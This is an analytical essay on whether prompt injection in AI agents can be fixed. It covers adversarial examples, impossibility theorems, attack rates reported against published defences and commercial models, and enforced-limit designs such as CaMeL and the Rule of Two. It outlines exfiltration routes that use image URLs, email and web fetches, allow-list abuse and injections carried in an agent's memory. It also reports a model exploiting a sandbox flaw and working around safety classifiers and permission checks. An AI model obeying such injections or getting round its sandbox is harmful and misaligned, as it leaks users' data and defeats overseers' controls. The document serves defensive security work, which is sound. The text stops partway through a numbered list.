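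The largest possible shift equals the size of the change to each pixel multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. A designer can shrink that sum. A classifier that uses only 100 pixels, with weights of 0.1, has a sum of 10, so the same attack moves its score by just 0.1. But it ignores the other 9,900 pixels, so it will make more mistakes on ordinary pictures if those pixels carry real evidence. The designer therefore faces a trade-off between resisting the attack and classifying ordinary pictures accurately. Even on the original classifier, pictures that score above 1.0 are safe from this attack. Real image classifiers are not linear, although many behave approximately linearly over small changes.

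In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues explained why training would pick up such fragile evidence. They altered pictures slightly so that a classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and labelled the altered pictures with the mistaken class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new classifier trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs, though people don't notice them. A classifier trained for accuracy tends to use those patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can easily change them.

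Something similar may explain the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. In ordinary training data, text inside user markers nearly always reads like a user's writing, so style is good evidence of role unless someone deliberately imitates it.

People recognise stop signs and are not fooled by a 1% change in brightness, which is the best objection to treating this weakness as permanent. Recognition without this fragility is possible, but no known way of training machines achieves it. Progress has been slow. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best classifier withstood a standard suite of attacks on about 74% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, whereas classifiers get nearly all of the unaltered pictures right.

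Attackers can optimise text similarly, by searching for strings of tokens that push a model's output in the direction they want. The defence StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack in its tests to below 2%, but one optimised attack still succeeded 58% of the time. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found StruQ and another defence, SecAlign, weaker than first reported, partly because the original tests had relied mostly on a single injected sentence. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reached success rates of up to 70% against the same two defences, using attacks with access to the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a defence that uses a reliable outside record of which parts of the input to distrust, which an image classifier usually lacks.

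### What the theorems prove

Several theorems seem to establish that language models can't be secured, and how much each one proves depends on its assumptions.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf and colleagues proved that if a model has any chance of showing some behaviour, prompts exist that trigger it, with a probability that rises with the length of the prompt. Their framework treats the model as a blend of a well-behaved source of text and a badly behaved one. A sentence in the prompt shifts the odds towards the badly behaved source if that source is more likely to produce it. Suppose the badly behaved source initially makes up one millionth of the blend, and is ten times as likely as the well-behaved source to produce each sentence of the prompt. After six sentences the odds are about even, and after nine they are about a thousand to one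 in favour of the badly behaved source. If further training made that source a thousand times rarer, an attacker would need three more sentences to reach the same odds.

This explains why making a behaviour rare offers less protection than it seems to. But the theorem assumes that the model splits into two sources that a prompt can keep distinguishing, and nobody has shown this for commercial models. It also doesn't cover how hard the prompt is to find. The prompt may be too long for a product that accepts only short inputs.

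Other results concern filters, which check the text going into or coming out of a model. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter can't reliably judge meaning. One part of the argument uses a classic result of computer science, that no program can decide for every other program whether it has a given behaviour. A model can write programs, so no filter can judge all of them. That result assumes programs that may run without limit, and a company can refuse to release any program it hasn't tested. A more practical part of the argument is that if a user can get the model to reply in a code the filter doesn't know, a forbidden text can look like any harmless string. The filter must then block harmless strings or let forbidden ones through. A filter that blocks everything except plain prose avoids this problem, but it also blocks whatever else customers wanted from the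 model.

Ball and colleagues made the point about computing power precise in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). Companies usually want a filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects. An attacker can exploit the difference by hiding a request in a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter can't. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, there are models for which no efficient filter can tell such prompts from innocent ones, and filtering the outputs can be just as intractable. The result covers filters that see only the model's inputs and outputs. A safeguard that is as powerful as the model or can inspect its internal calculations might still work, and a model that declines to solve users' puzzles would not be open to this attack. Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence can't be separated from judgement, which is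 an argument for building the safeguard into the model.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) examine the channel that instructions and data share. They require that a model's security decisions, such as whether to refuse or to call a tool, stay the same when an attacker rephrases or re-encodes a text without changing its meaning. Their proof starts with how well anyone could tell from the model's internal numbers whether a text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The smallest achievable error is ½(1 − D), where D measures how different trusted and untrusted text look inside the model, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At D = 0.9, the best possible guesser is wrong 5% of the time. The model must therefore rely on learned habits, and since training covers only finitely many of the unlimited possible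 phrasings, good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

That supports the middle claim of the previous section, that nobody has a fix with a guarantee. Pant and colleagues go further and conclude that perfect prevention is impossible, but their proof doesn't prove this. An untested phrasing might work, or it might fail. A model that refused everything would meet their requirement perfectly, although nobody would want to use it. A model that obeyed a malicious email in every phrasing would also meet it, so the requirement isn't the same as resistance to prompt injection. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, both models refused all five.

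The theorem does not apply to systems that enforce separation by design, such as those that process untrusted text separately or use a program outside the model to authorise tool calls. These systems can still be vulnerable. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among the exempt designs, but 36% of the attacks on one benchmark succeeded against ASIDE models.

A theorem in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) is limited in a similar way. It concerns real-analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any small region determine their values everywhere connected to it. If a model is such a function, one setting of its weights can't exactly match one formula on harmful inputs and an unrelated formula on benign inputs. But developers don't need an exact match, and a smooth function can come as close as they like to both formulas if the harmful and benign regions don't touch.

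Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem has the simplest proof, and it applies to any decision-maker, human or machine. Suppose an agent could face either of two situations that look identical to it. In one, the department head approved a refund, and in the other, an attacker made up the approval. The agent has the same information in both, so it must pay with the same probability p. The attack then succeeds with probability p, and the honest request fails with probability 1 − p. These two error rates always add up to 1, so better training can only lower one by raising the other.

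Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that the theorem doesn't show that such identical pairs always exist. A digital signature on the approval, or a phone call to the department head, would distinguish the two situations. The researchers expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This is plausible, but each company can check how many of its own agent's decisions depend on such claims.

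### Hallucination and the option of not answering

Whether the theorems on hallucination describe a permanent weakness depends on what the model is allowed to answer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala derived a minimum rate of false statements for models that predict text well, even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a follow-up by Kalai and colleagues, shows that the usual training objectives lead to errors even if the training data contain none. The analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on any particular kind of neural network.

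Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If someone's birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has difficulty telling it from a plausible wrong date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model with only its initial training will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

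The prediction assumes that the model answers. A program that looks up questions in a fixed table and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not inevitable. They attribute its persistence partly to how developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model can only gain by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

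A model that declines to answer more often is less useful. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) examines the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors, and notes that a confident response can still be false. A model therefore needs to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, an ability it also learns imperfectly from examples.

Hallucination is irreducible in a product that has to answer every question, but much easier to reduce in one that may decline. Attackers register software packages under names that models invent. A company can also make these inventions harmless, however often they occur, by changing its policy so that its machines install only packages on an approved list.

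### From a bad input to a successful attack

Most of these arguments show that a bad input exists, or that nobody can rule one out. An attacker still has to find it, and the effort required depends heavily on their access. Anyone who knows the stop sign classifier's weights can read off the worst direction immediately. Someone who can only submit pictures and see their scores could learn it by changing one pixel at a time, in about 10,001 attempts. Limiting each account to 20 pictures a day would slow that search but leave the classifier just as fragile.

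For language models, the search for a working attack is sometimes short. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let one model write deceptive emails to an email assistant whose system prompt it had seen, with up to 15 revisions in each of three attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, and its first email was enough in 61.4%. The best emails also worked unchanged on three other models between 63% and 93% of the time, so an attacker could develop an attack on one product and use it on another. By contrast, the attackers in the study by Zhang and colleagues had almost no success, even with full access to the weights and 2,000 optimisation steps for each attack. Neither outcome follows from a theorem, so a team has to measure how much effort an attack takes on its own system, and the answer can change when attackers improve.

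An attack on the model can also succeed without harming anyone. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves this for one kind of agent, and the proof was checked with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematics step by step. The agent must fix its plan, the list of tool calls the task needs, before it reads anything untrusted. A monitor, which is an ordinary program, then allows or denies each call. The paper compares this agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions from untrusted sources. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't also learn from the twin.

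In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks an agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number and then reads the email, which includes an instruction to fetch a web address containing that number. If the agent can fetch web pages, the attacker gets the number. If the monitor withdraws that tool when the agent first reads untrusted text, the request fails even if the model obeys the instruction. Dongol proved that permanently withdrawing every tool an injected instruction could use, no later than the first untrusted read, prevents all leaks added by such instructions. The proof covers a model that obeys every instruction it reads, as long as each injected instruction triggers a single tool call and the model's decisions about when to obey don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's replies.

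If the plan withdraws the tool only after the agent has read the email, the agent can still obey an instruction in the email and send out whatever it already has in memory. The theorem also doesn't cover injected actions that do damage without leaking information, or agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because those agents have no fixed plan to compare with.

Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call would also pass the test, so a developer has to check separately that the agent can still do its job. Under this rule, the law firm's assistant could summarise the morning's email but couldn't reply to the senders afterwards, because it would no longer have the tool for sending email.

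## What defences have achieved: lower attack rates and enforced limits

Dongol's monitor prevents leaks even when the model obeys every instruction it reads. Most defences against prompt injection can't do that, because they depend on a model judging text correctly. Developers mark untrusted text as data, add a second model that scans for attacks, or train the main model to ignore planted instructions. These measures lower the share of attacks that succeed.

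An enforced limit is a rule in ordinary software that applies regardless of what the model outputs. For example, a mail server might refuse to deliver anything the law firm's assistant sends to an outside address. To tell the two kinds of defence apart, a team can assume that an attacker has fooled every model in the system, including the one that scans for attacks. Training and scanning would then give no protection, but the mail server would still block email to outside addresses.

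### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks of this kind. Researchers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

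In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to propose better ones. One version used the model's weights to work out its changes. Another trained a language model to write attacks, and a third kept the best texts from each round and had a model vary them. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best.

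| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
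| Hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Attack success rates differed greatly between fixed and adaptive tests. Several of these results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks. Its own attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks part of the text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks against it.

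Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of training as a defence with earlier experience in image classification. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't protect classifiers against new alterations. Only training that kept generating fresh attacks gave meaningful robustness, and then only against the type of attack it had used. Detectors failed because many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

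Human attackers still did better than automated ones. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. A company that tests its product only with an automated attacker may therefore overestimate how safe the product is.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from several benchmarks and kinds of attack. They also don't measure the resources an attack would require. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power who knows the defence, and their attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score as feedback. A stranger who emails the law firm would not start with that knowledge or feedback. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a useful but limited layer that stops unsophisticated attacks. Their results are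 strong evidence against the near-zero rates in the original papers, but much weaker evidence about how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

### Injection rates in late 2026

Developers now publish some injection rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, includes a comparison across companies by Gray Swan, a security firm that holds public competitions in which people attack AI agents. Gray Swan selected 1,804 competition attacks that worked on several models, covering 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen.

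A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 15-attempt rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's average is based on only five successes in about 7,100 runs, and results varied by setting. The 15-attempt rate was 4.1% for tasks on a computer screen and zero for tool use.

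Those attacks were a fixed collection, so Anthropic also reports tests with attackers that had prepared for the scenarios. Gray Swan's tool Shade learned to attack earlier Claude models on the same scenarios it later used against the new ones. The browser tests instead took attacks generated against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and ran them against Fable 5.1. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

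| Setting for Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer by its screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browsing, attacks made for Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

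The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios. The only difference is that Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Without safeguards, the second attacker raised the rate for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, from 2.68% to 90.93%. A customer who had read only the first figure would have thought Opus 5 fairly safe for coding. Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the target system in advance and risk detection with every attempt. That is a reasonable objection to treating either figure as a forecast.

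Much of Fable 5.1's result comes from an unrelated safeguard. When a classifier suspects that a request concerns hacking, the product passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That result may overstate Fable 5.1's robustness, because the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. Even so, a company could remove part of the exposure by choosing a more robust fallback model, without any advance in prompt injection research.

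Other developers publish less. VentureBeat found in June 2026 that Google and Meta gave no injection rate in their system cards. OpenAI tested known attacks in a single setting and reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. This means that 3.7% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, compared with 0.2% against GPT-5.4-thinking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when an attack arrived directly in the chat, but more when it came through tools or outside content.

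Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan figures from July, when the 15-attempt attack success rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5. By September the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%, but Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests now included the fallback to older models. Figures published under the same benchmark name may therefore not be comparable.

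Newer releases continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reported gains for a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

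1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, the developer needs a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

Real attempts usually aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates from Gray Swan's tests of the model: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

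One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker will almost certainly have broken the one weak scenario and none of the rest, so only 10% of the scenarios are broken. Applied to the average success rate of 5%, the formula would predict near-certain success in every scenario. The coding tests of Fable 5.1 show a similar pattern. With safeguards on, Shade broke 18 of the 40 scenarios, whereas a uniform rate of 2.05% over 200 independent attempts would have broken about 39.

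A company can't take much comfort from this, because it doesn't know in advance whether its product resembles a weak scenario. The risk can also rise faster than the formula predicts, because an attacker who learns from each failure makes better attempts later.

An attack that works on one victim is also more likely to work on others. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the outcomes were independent and the success rate were 1%, about ten of the agents that read it would obey. But if all the agents use the same model in a similar product, the email may fail nearly everywhere or work nearly everywhere. The same average rate could therefore reflect a steady series of isolated incidents or a rare event that affects all customers at once.

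### Agents that can't take new orders

Enforced limits hold however many times an attacker tries. A correctly built mail server has no chance of delivering a forbidden message, even on the millionth attempt. But it is hard to find limits that still leave an agent useful. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so they describe six designs for agents that do less.

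The most restrictive of these designs is the action selector. The model turns a customer's request into one of a few prepared actions, such as fetching a link to the latest order. It never receives the result, so text that comes back from the action can't influence it.

A plan-then-execute agent, like the one in Dongol's proof, fixes its list of actions before it reads any results. If a lawyer asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a colleague, the plan is to read the calendar and then email that colleague. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email, because the model writes it after reading the calendar.

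The map-reduce design processes each document separately. If the task is to email this month's invoices to the accounts department, a separate model with no tools reads each file and may return only "yes" or "no". Ordinary software collects the files marked "yes", and another model emails them. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the emailing model search the rest of the disk.

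The dual-model design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, applies this to more varied tasks. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the task requires an address from an email, the quarantined model finds it, and the privileged model receives only a placeholder such as `$ADDRESS`. Ordinary software fills in the real value when it sends the message.

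These four designs trust the user's request, which is a mistake if the user is hostile or has pasted in text from a malicious website. Context minimisation partly solves this by deleting the request once the system no longer needs it. A car dealer's chatbot, for instance, first turns a customer's message into a database search for current offers. The software removes the message before the model writes its reply, so a hidden demand for a large discount can't affect the quoted price.

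The sixth design, code-then-execute, replaces the plan with a complete computer program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, implements this design.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which combines the two models of the dual design with a program and a set of rules about where data may go. Suppose a lawyer tells the assistant to send the Ortiz lease to the address in Ms Ortiz's latest email.

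1. The privileged model reads only the lawyer's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts an address, fetches the lease and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Nothing in the email can add a line.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a required format and has no tools.
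4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

The fourth and fifth steps are the main advance on the dual-model design. By tampering with the email, an attacker could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then send the lease to the wrong person while still following its plan. CaMeL's label shows that the address came from an email and not from the lawyer. A policy that allows leases to be sent only to people already on the case would block the message, even though both models did what the attacker wanted.

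This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some tasks are awkward because the next step depends on something the agent has to read first. "Do whatever the client asks in this email" is the extreme case, since the lawyer is letting whoever wrote the email choose the action.

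CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data flows, but not whether the content is true. If a malicious email contains an instruction for the quarantined model to report falsely that the hearing is on Friday, the lawyer may read "Friday" in a summary even though the system followed every data-flow rule. The guarantee also depends on the right policies. Attacks get through if a policy is too loose, and users get so many approval requests that they stop reading them if it is too strict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Some information can also leak indirectly, for instance if a secret value determines how many times the program contacts an outside server.

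### Simpler rules for combining abilities

Few companies will write an interpreter, so security specialists have also proposed rules that a team can apply to an agent's list of tools. In June 2025 Willison named one combination of capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect a secret and send it to the stranger. The law firm's assistant has all three as soon as it can read the mailbox and reply to messages. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft, if the removal is complete.

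Meta's Rule of Two, published that October, extends the idea beyond theft. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. The third property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta because it also includes actions such as deleting a file or approving a payment, which can do harm without sending anything out.

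The main objection to both rules is that two properties are sometimes enough to cause harm. An agent that reads public bug reports and publishes software updates may hold no secrets, but a malicious report could still get it to publish a harmful update to thousands of users. Willison raised this point about the Rule of Two soon after it appeared. An agent with only the first two properties can also do damage, since a stranger's email might alter a summary that a lawyer relies on. So a team that satisfies the rule has reduced the ways an attack can do harm, but it still has to examine the two properties that remain.

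Counting by session creates another gap if the agent has a memory. In the morning, it might read a stranger's email and save a note about it. In the afternoon, in a new session with no new untrusted input, it might read the note and then send out a confidential file. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, but the attacker's text has reached an agent that can read private data and send it out. The software can close this gap only by treating the saved note as untrusted too.

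Allow-lists, which permit an agent to contact only approved addresses, have a similar problem. Suppose the firm's assistant can connect only to the firm's website and a popular file-sharing service. An attacker can open an account on that service and tell the assistant to upload the files there. The network rule permits the connection because it checks the name of the service, not the owner of the account, and the upload looks like normal business traffic. A narrower rule that permits only the firm's own account would block this route for every input. An overly broad allow-list is therefore a remediable defect, even though the model's tendency to follow the attacker's instruction is not.

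A more flexible rule comes from the confused deputy problem. When a model reads a text, its privileges drop to those of whoever wrote it. If it reads several texts, it keeps only the privileges that the user and all the authors have in common:

privileges after reading = user ∩ author 1 ∩ author 2 ∩ …

If a client may view only their own case file, the assistant can open only that file after reading the client's email. After reading an email from a stranger, it can do only what any member of the public could do. The model may still obey the stranger, but the stranger can't use it to do anything they couldn't have done directly.

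If the rule were applied strictly, an assistant would have almost no privileges left after reading a morning's email from 30 people. The developer can avoid this by processing each message in a fresh sequence with its sender's privileges, and using ordinary software to put the 30 summaries on one page. Each sender can then distort only the summary of their own message.

The rule has two weak points. It limits what the model can fetch after reading the text, but it doesn't erase confidential material already in the sequence, so the order of reading matters, as it did in Dongol's proof. It also requires software that can identify who wrote a text. An email from a trusted partner's account may quote a stranger's message, or may have been sent by an attacker who stole the partner's password.

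### How far enforced limits have reached products

As of late 2026, the best-documented defences in large commercial agents still mainly lowered the rate of successful attacks. Anthropic's products use probes that inspect the results of tool calls for text resembling an injected instruction. Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks tool calls it flags as dangerous. The classifier resembles an enforced limit because it runs outside the main model and acts on tool calls, but its decisions are learned, so it can get a call wrong.

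Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get through. More would get through if the attacks that fool one layer also tend to fool the other, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks got past combinations of detectors. Google also describes layered defences for Gemini in Workspace, its office products, and a continuous search for new attacks so it can respond to them. A company needs such a search when its defences can't cover every input in advance.

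The test results also show how little the stricter designs had spread to general-purpose agents. In an agent with a fixed plan, a planted instruction can't add a tool call. In some tests of coding and browsing agents, planted instructions did cause unwanted actions. These agents choose their next step after reading untrusted text, because customers want them to handle tasks that nobody has planned in advance.

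Simpler limits are easier to adopt because a company can add them without waiting for a new kind of model. A developer can withhold a tool from an agent, require approval for payments, or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. OpenAI also advises giving an agent the same controls as an employee, such as a cap on refunds. These limits protect only the actions they cover.

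### Falling rates and exposure that moves

Recent tests give serious reason to think that developers are solving prompt injection. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. By September the rate for Fable 5.1 in that setting was 0.07%, although the two tests may have used different attackers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these rates hold in ordinary use, many companies will lose more money to stolen passwords than to prompt injection.

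The test of Fable 5.1 recorded no successful attacks in 110 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios, at the usual 95% confidence level. They weren't a random sample, and the attackers had prepared their texts against an older model, so the test doesn't show how auto mode would fare against someone who had spent weeks on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

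The coding results are the best reason not to reclassify the weakness yet. Opus 5 went from an apparently low attack rate to failing nine times in ten, without any change to the model. A patch for a buffer overflow doesn't stop working because an attacker has trained for longer. Until there is reason to expect a defence to keep working against attackers who train for longer, a lower attack rate makes harm less likely but leaves the weakness irreducible. That may still be enough protection for a low-value target.

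Enforced limits do more, because they can make a particular finding fixable. If the law firm blocks every route out, a stranger's email can no longer make the assistant send client files to an outsider. The email can still make the assistant give the lawyer false information. That is a separate finding, and neither a rule about tools nor a dependable record of each text's source would fix it.

Some of the exposure also moves into the software that enforces the limits. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Its own monitoring also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. No attacker was involved in those cases, as the model was trying to finish the user's task.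 But a hole in a sandbox or a broken permission check is an ordinary software bug, so an engineer can find it, fix it and run a test that passes every time.

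## Splitting one finding into fixable and unfixable parts

A report of an attack on an AI product usually describes an attack chain, which is several weaknesses that worked together. If a stranger's email gets a law firm's AI assistant to send out a client's file, then the model followed the email's instructions, the software let it open the file, and some route out of the firm was open. The firm can close the route, but no model it could buy is certain to ignore the email. Each weakness therefore needs its own classification. Filing the whole report as irreducible may leave the route open for no reason, while filing it as fixed once the route is closed hides the fact that the model is as easy to mislead as before.

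### Injection as a delivery route

Bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025) that prompt injection is usually just the way an attack reaches a product. He estimates that in about 95% of cases, the actual vulnerability is what the application lets the model do once an attacker has influenced it. He gives no count to support that figure, and despite his title, he accepts that injection is occasionally a vulnerability in itself.

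Thacker describes three bugs in an application that lets people chat with their email. In each, the attacker emails the victim a "note for AI" and waits for the victim to ask for a summary of the inbox.

- The note asks for an image whose web address contains the summary. The victim's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the summary to the attacker's server.
- The note asks the assistant to email the summary to the attacker.
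- The note asks the assistant to fetch a web page whose address contains the summary.

The injected text is nearly the same in all three bugs, but each needs a different fix. For the first, the developer can stop the application from loading outside images without approval, or allow them only from a few trusted domains. For the second, the application can ask the user to approve each outgoing email. For the third, the developer can remove web access, ask for approval, or let the assistant fetch only addresses that the user supplied.

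Thacker complains that some companies see "prompt injection" in several such reports and close all but one as duplicates. The bounty hunter loses a reward, and the developer may fix the image route and leave the other two open. He advises hunters to name a finding after what the attacker achieved, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". Bounty hunters benefit when companies count more bugs, but anyone can check that the bugs are separate by fixing one and retrying the other two attacks.

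Some of Thacker's repairs are weaker than others. Removing web access closes that route for every input. An approval prompt helps only if the user reads it, so it is a mitigation. A list of trusted domains guarantees which servers the browser will contact, but it doesn't control what those servers do with the request.

### The case for calling injection the vulnerability

Daniel Miessler, a friend who had debated the question with Thacker, replied the same month in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025). He compares an application that uses a language model to the Pope, who has to walk into crowds. He argues that being close to thousands of strangers is a vulnerability even though the job requires it, and that accepting a vulnerability doesn't remove it. He also points out that security specialists list SQL injection as a weakness in its own right, CWE-89, and that nobody dismisses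 it as a delivery route.

The comparison with SQL injection supports the name better than it supports any particular response. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, and Miessler acknowledges that ordinary language has no equivalent. His more practical argument is that people who consider injection inevitable will stop looking for designs that avoid it, such as cryptographically signed instructions.

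Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, took a position between the two. It called indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models and "not necessarily a vulnerability", but it counts an injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact such as data theft. Miessler makes a similar concession for bounty programmes, where he thinks a report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact.

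Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "root cause". When every link in a chain is necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the harm, so causation alone doesn't make one of them the root. Thacker picks the link that the developer can remove, and Miessler picks the link that all the attacks share. Thacker's three bugs fit into one expression:

theft = injection AND access to the mailbox AND (image OR email OR web request)

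An attack needs every part joined by AND, but only one of the three routes. Blocking outside images stops the first attack but not the other two. Training that halves the chance that the model obeys roughly halves the success rate of all three, and probably of some attacks not yet reported, but eliminates none of them. A team has reason to do both, but can't record both properly under a single verdict.

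### Sorting a chain link by link

Splitting a finding takes four steps.

1. List the events that led to the harm, each with the component that allowed it, such as the model, a filter, a tool or a network setting.
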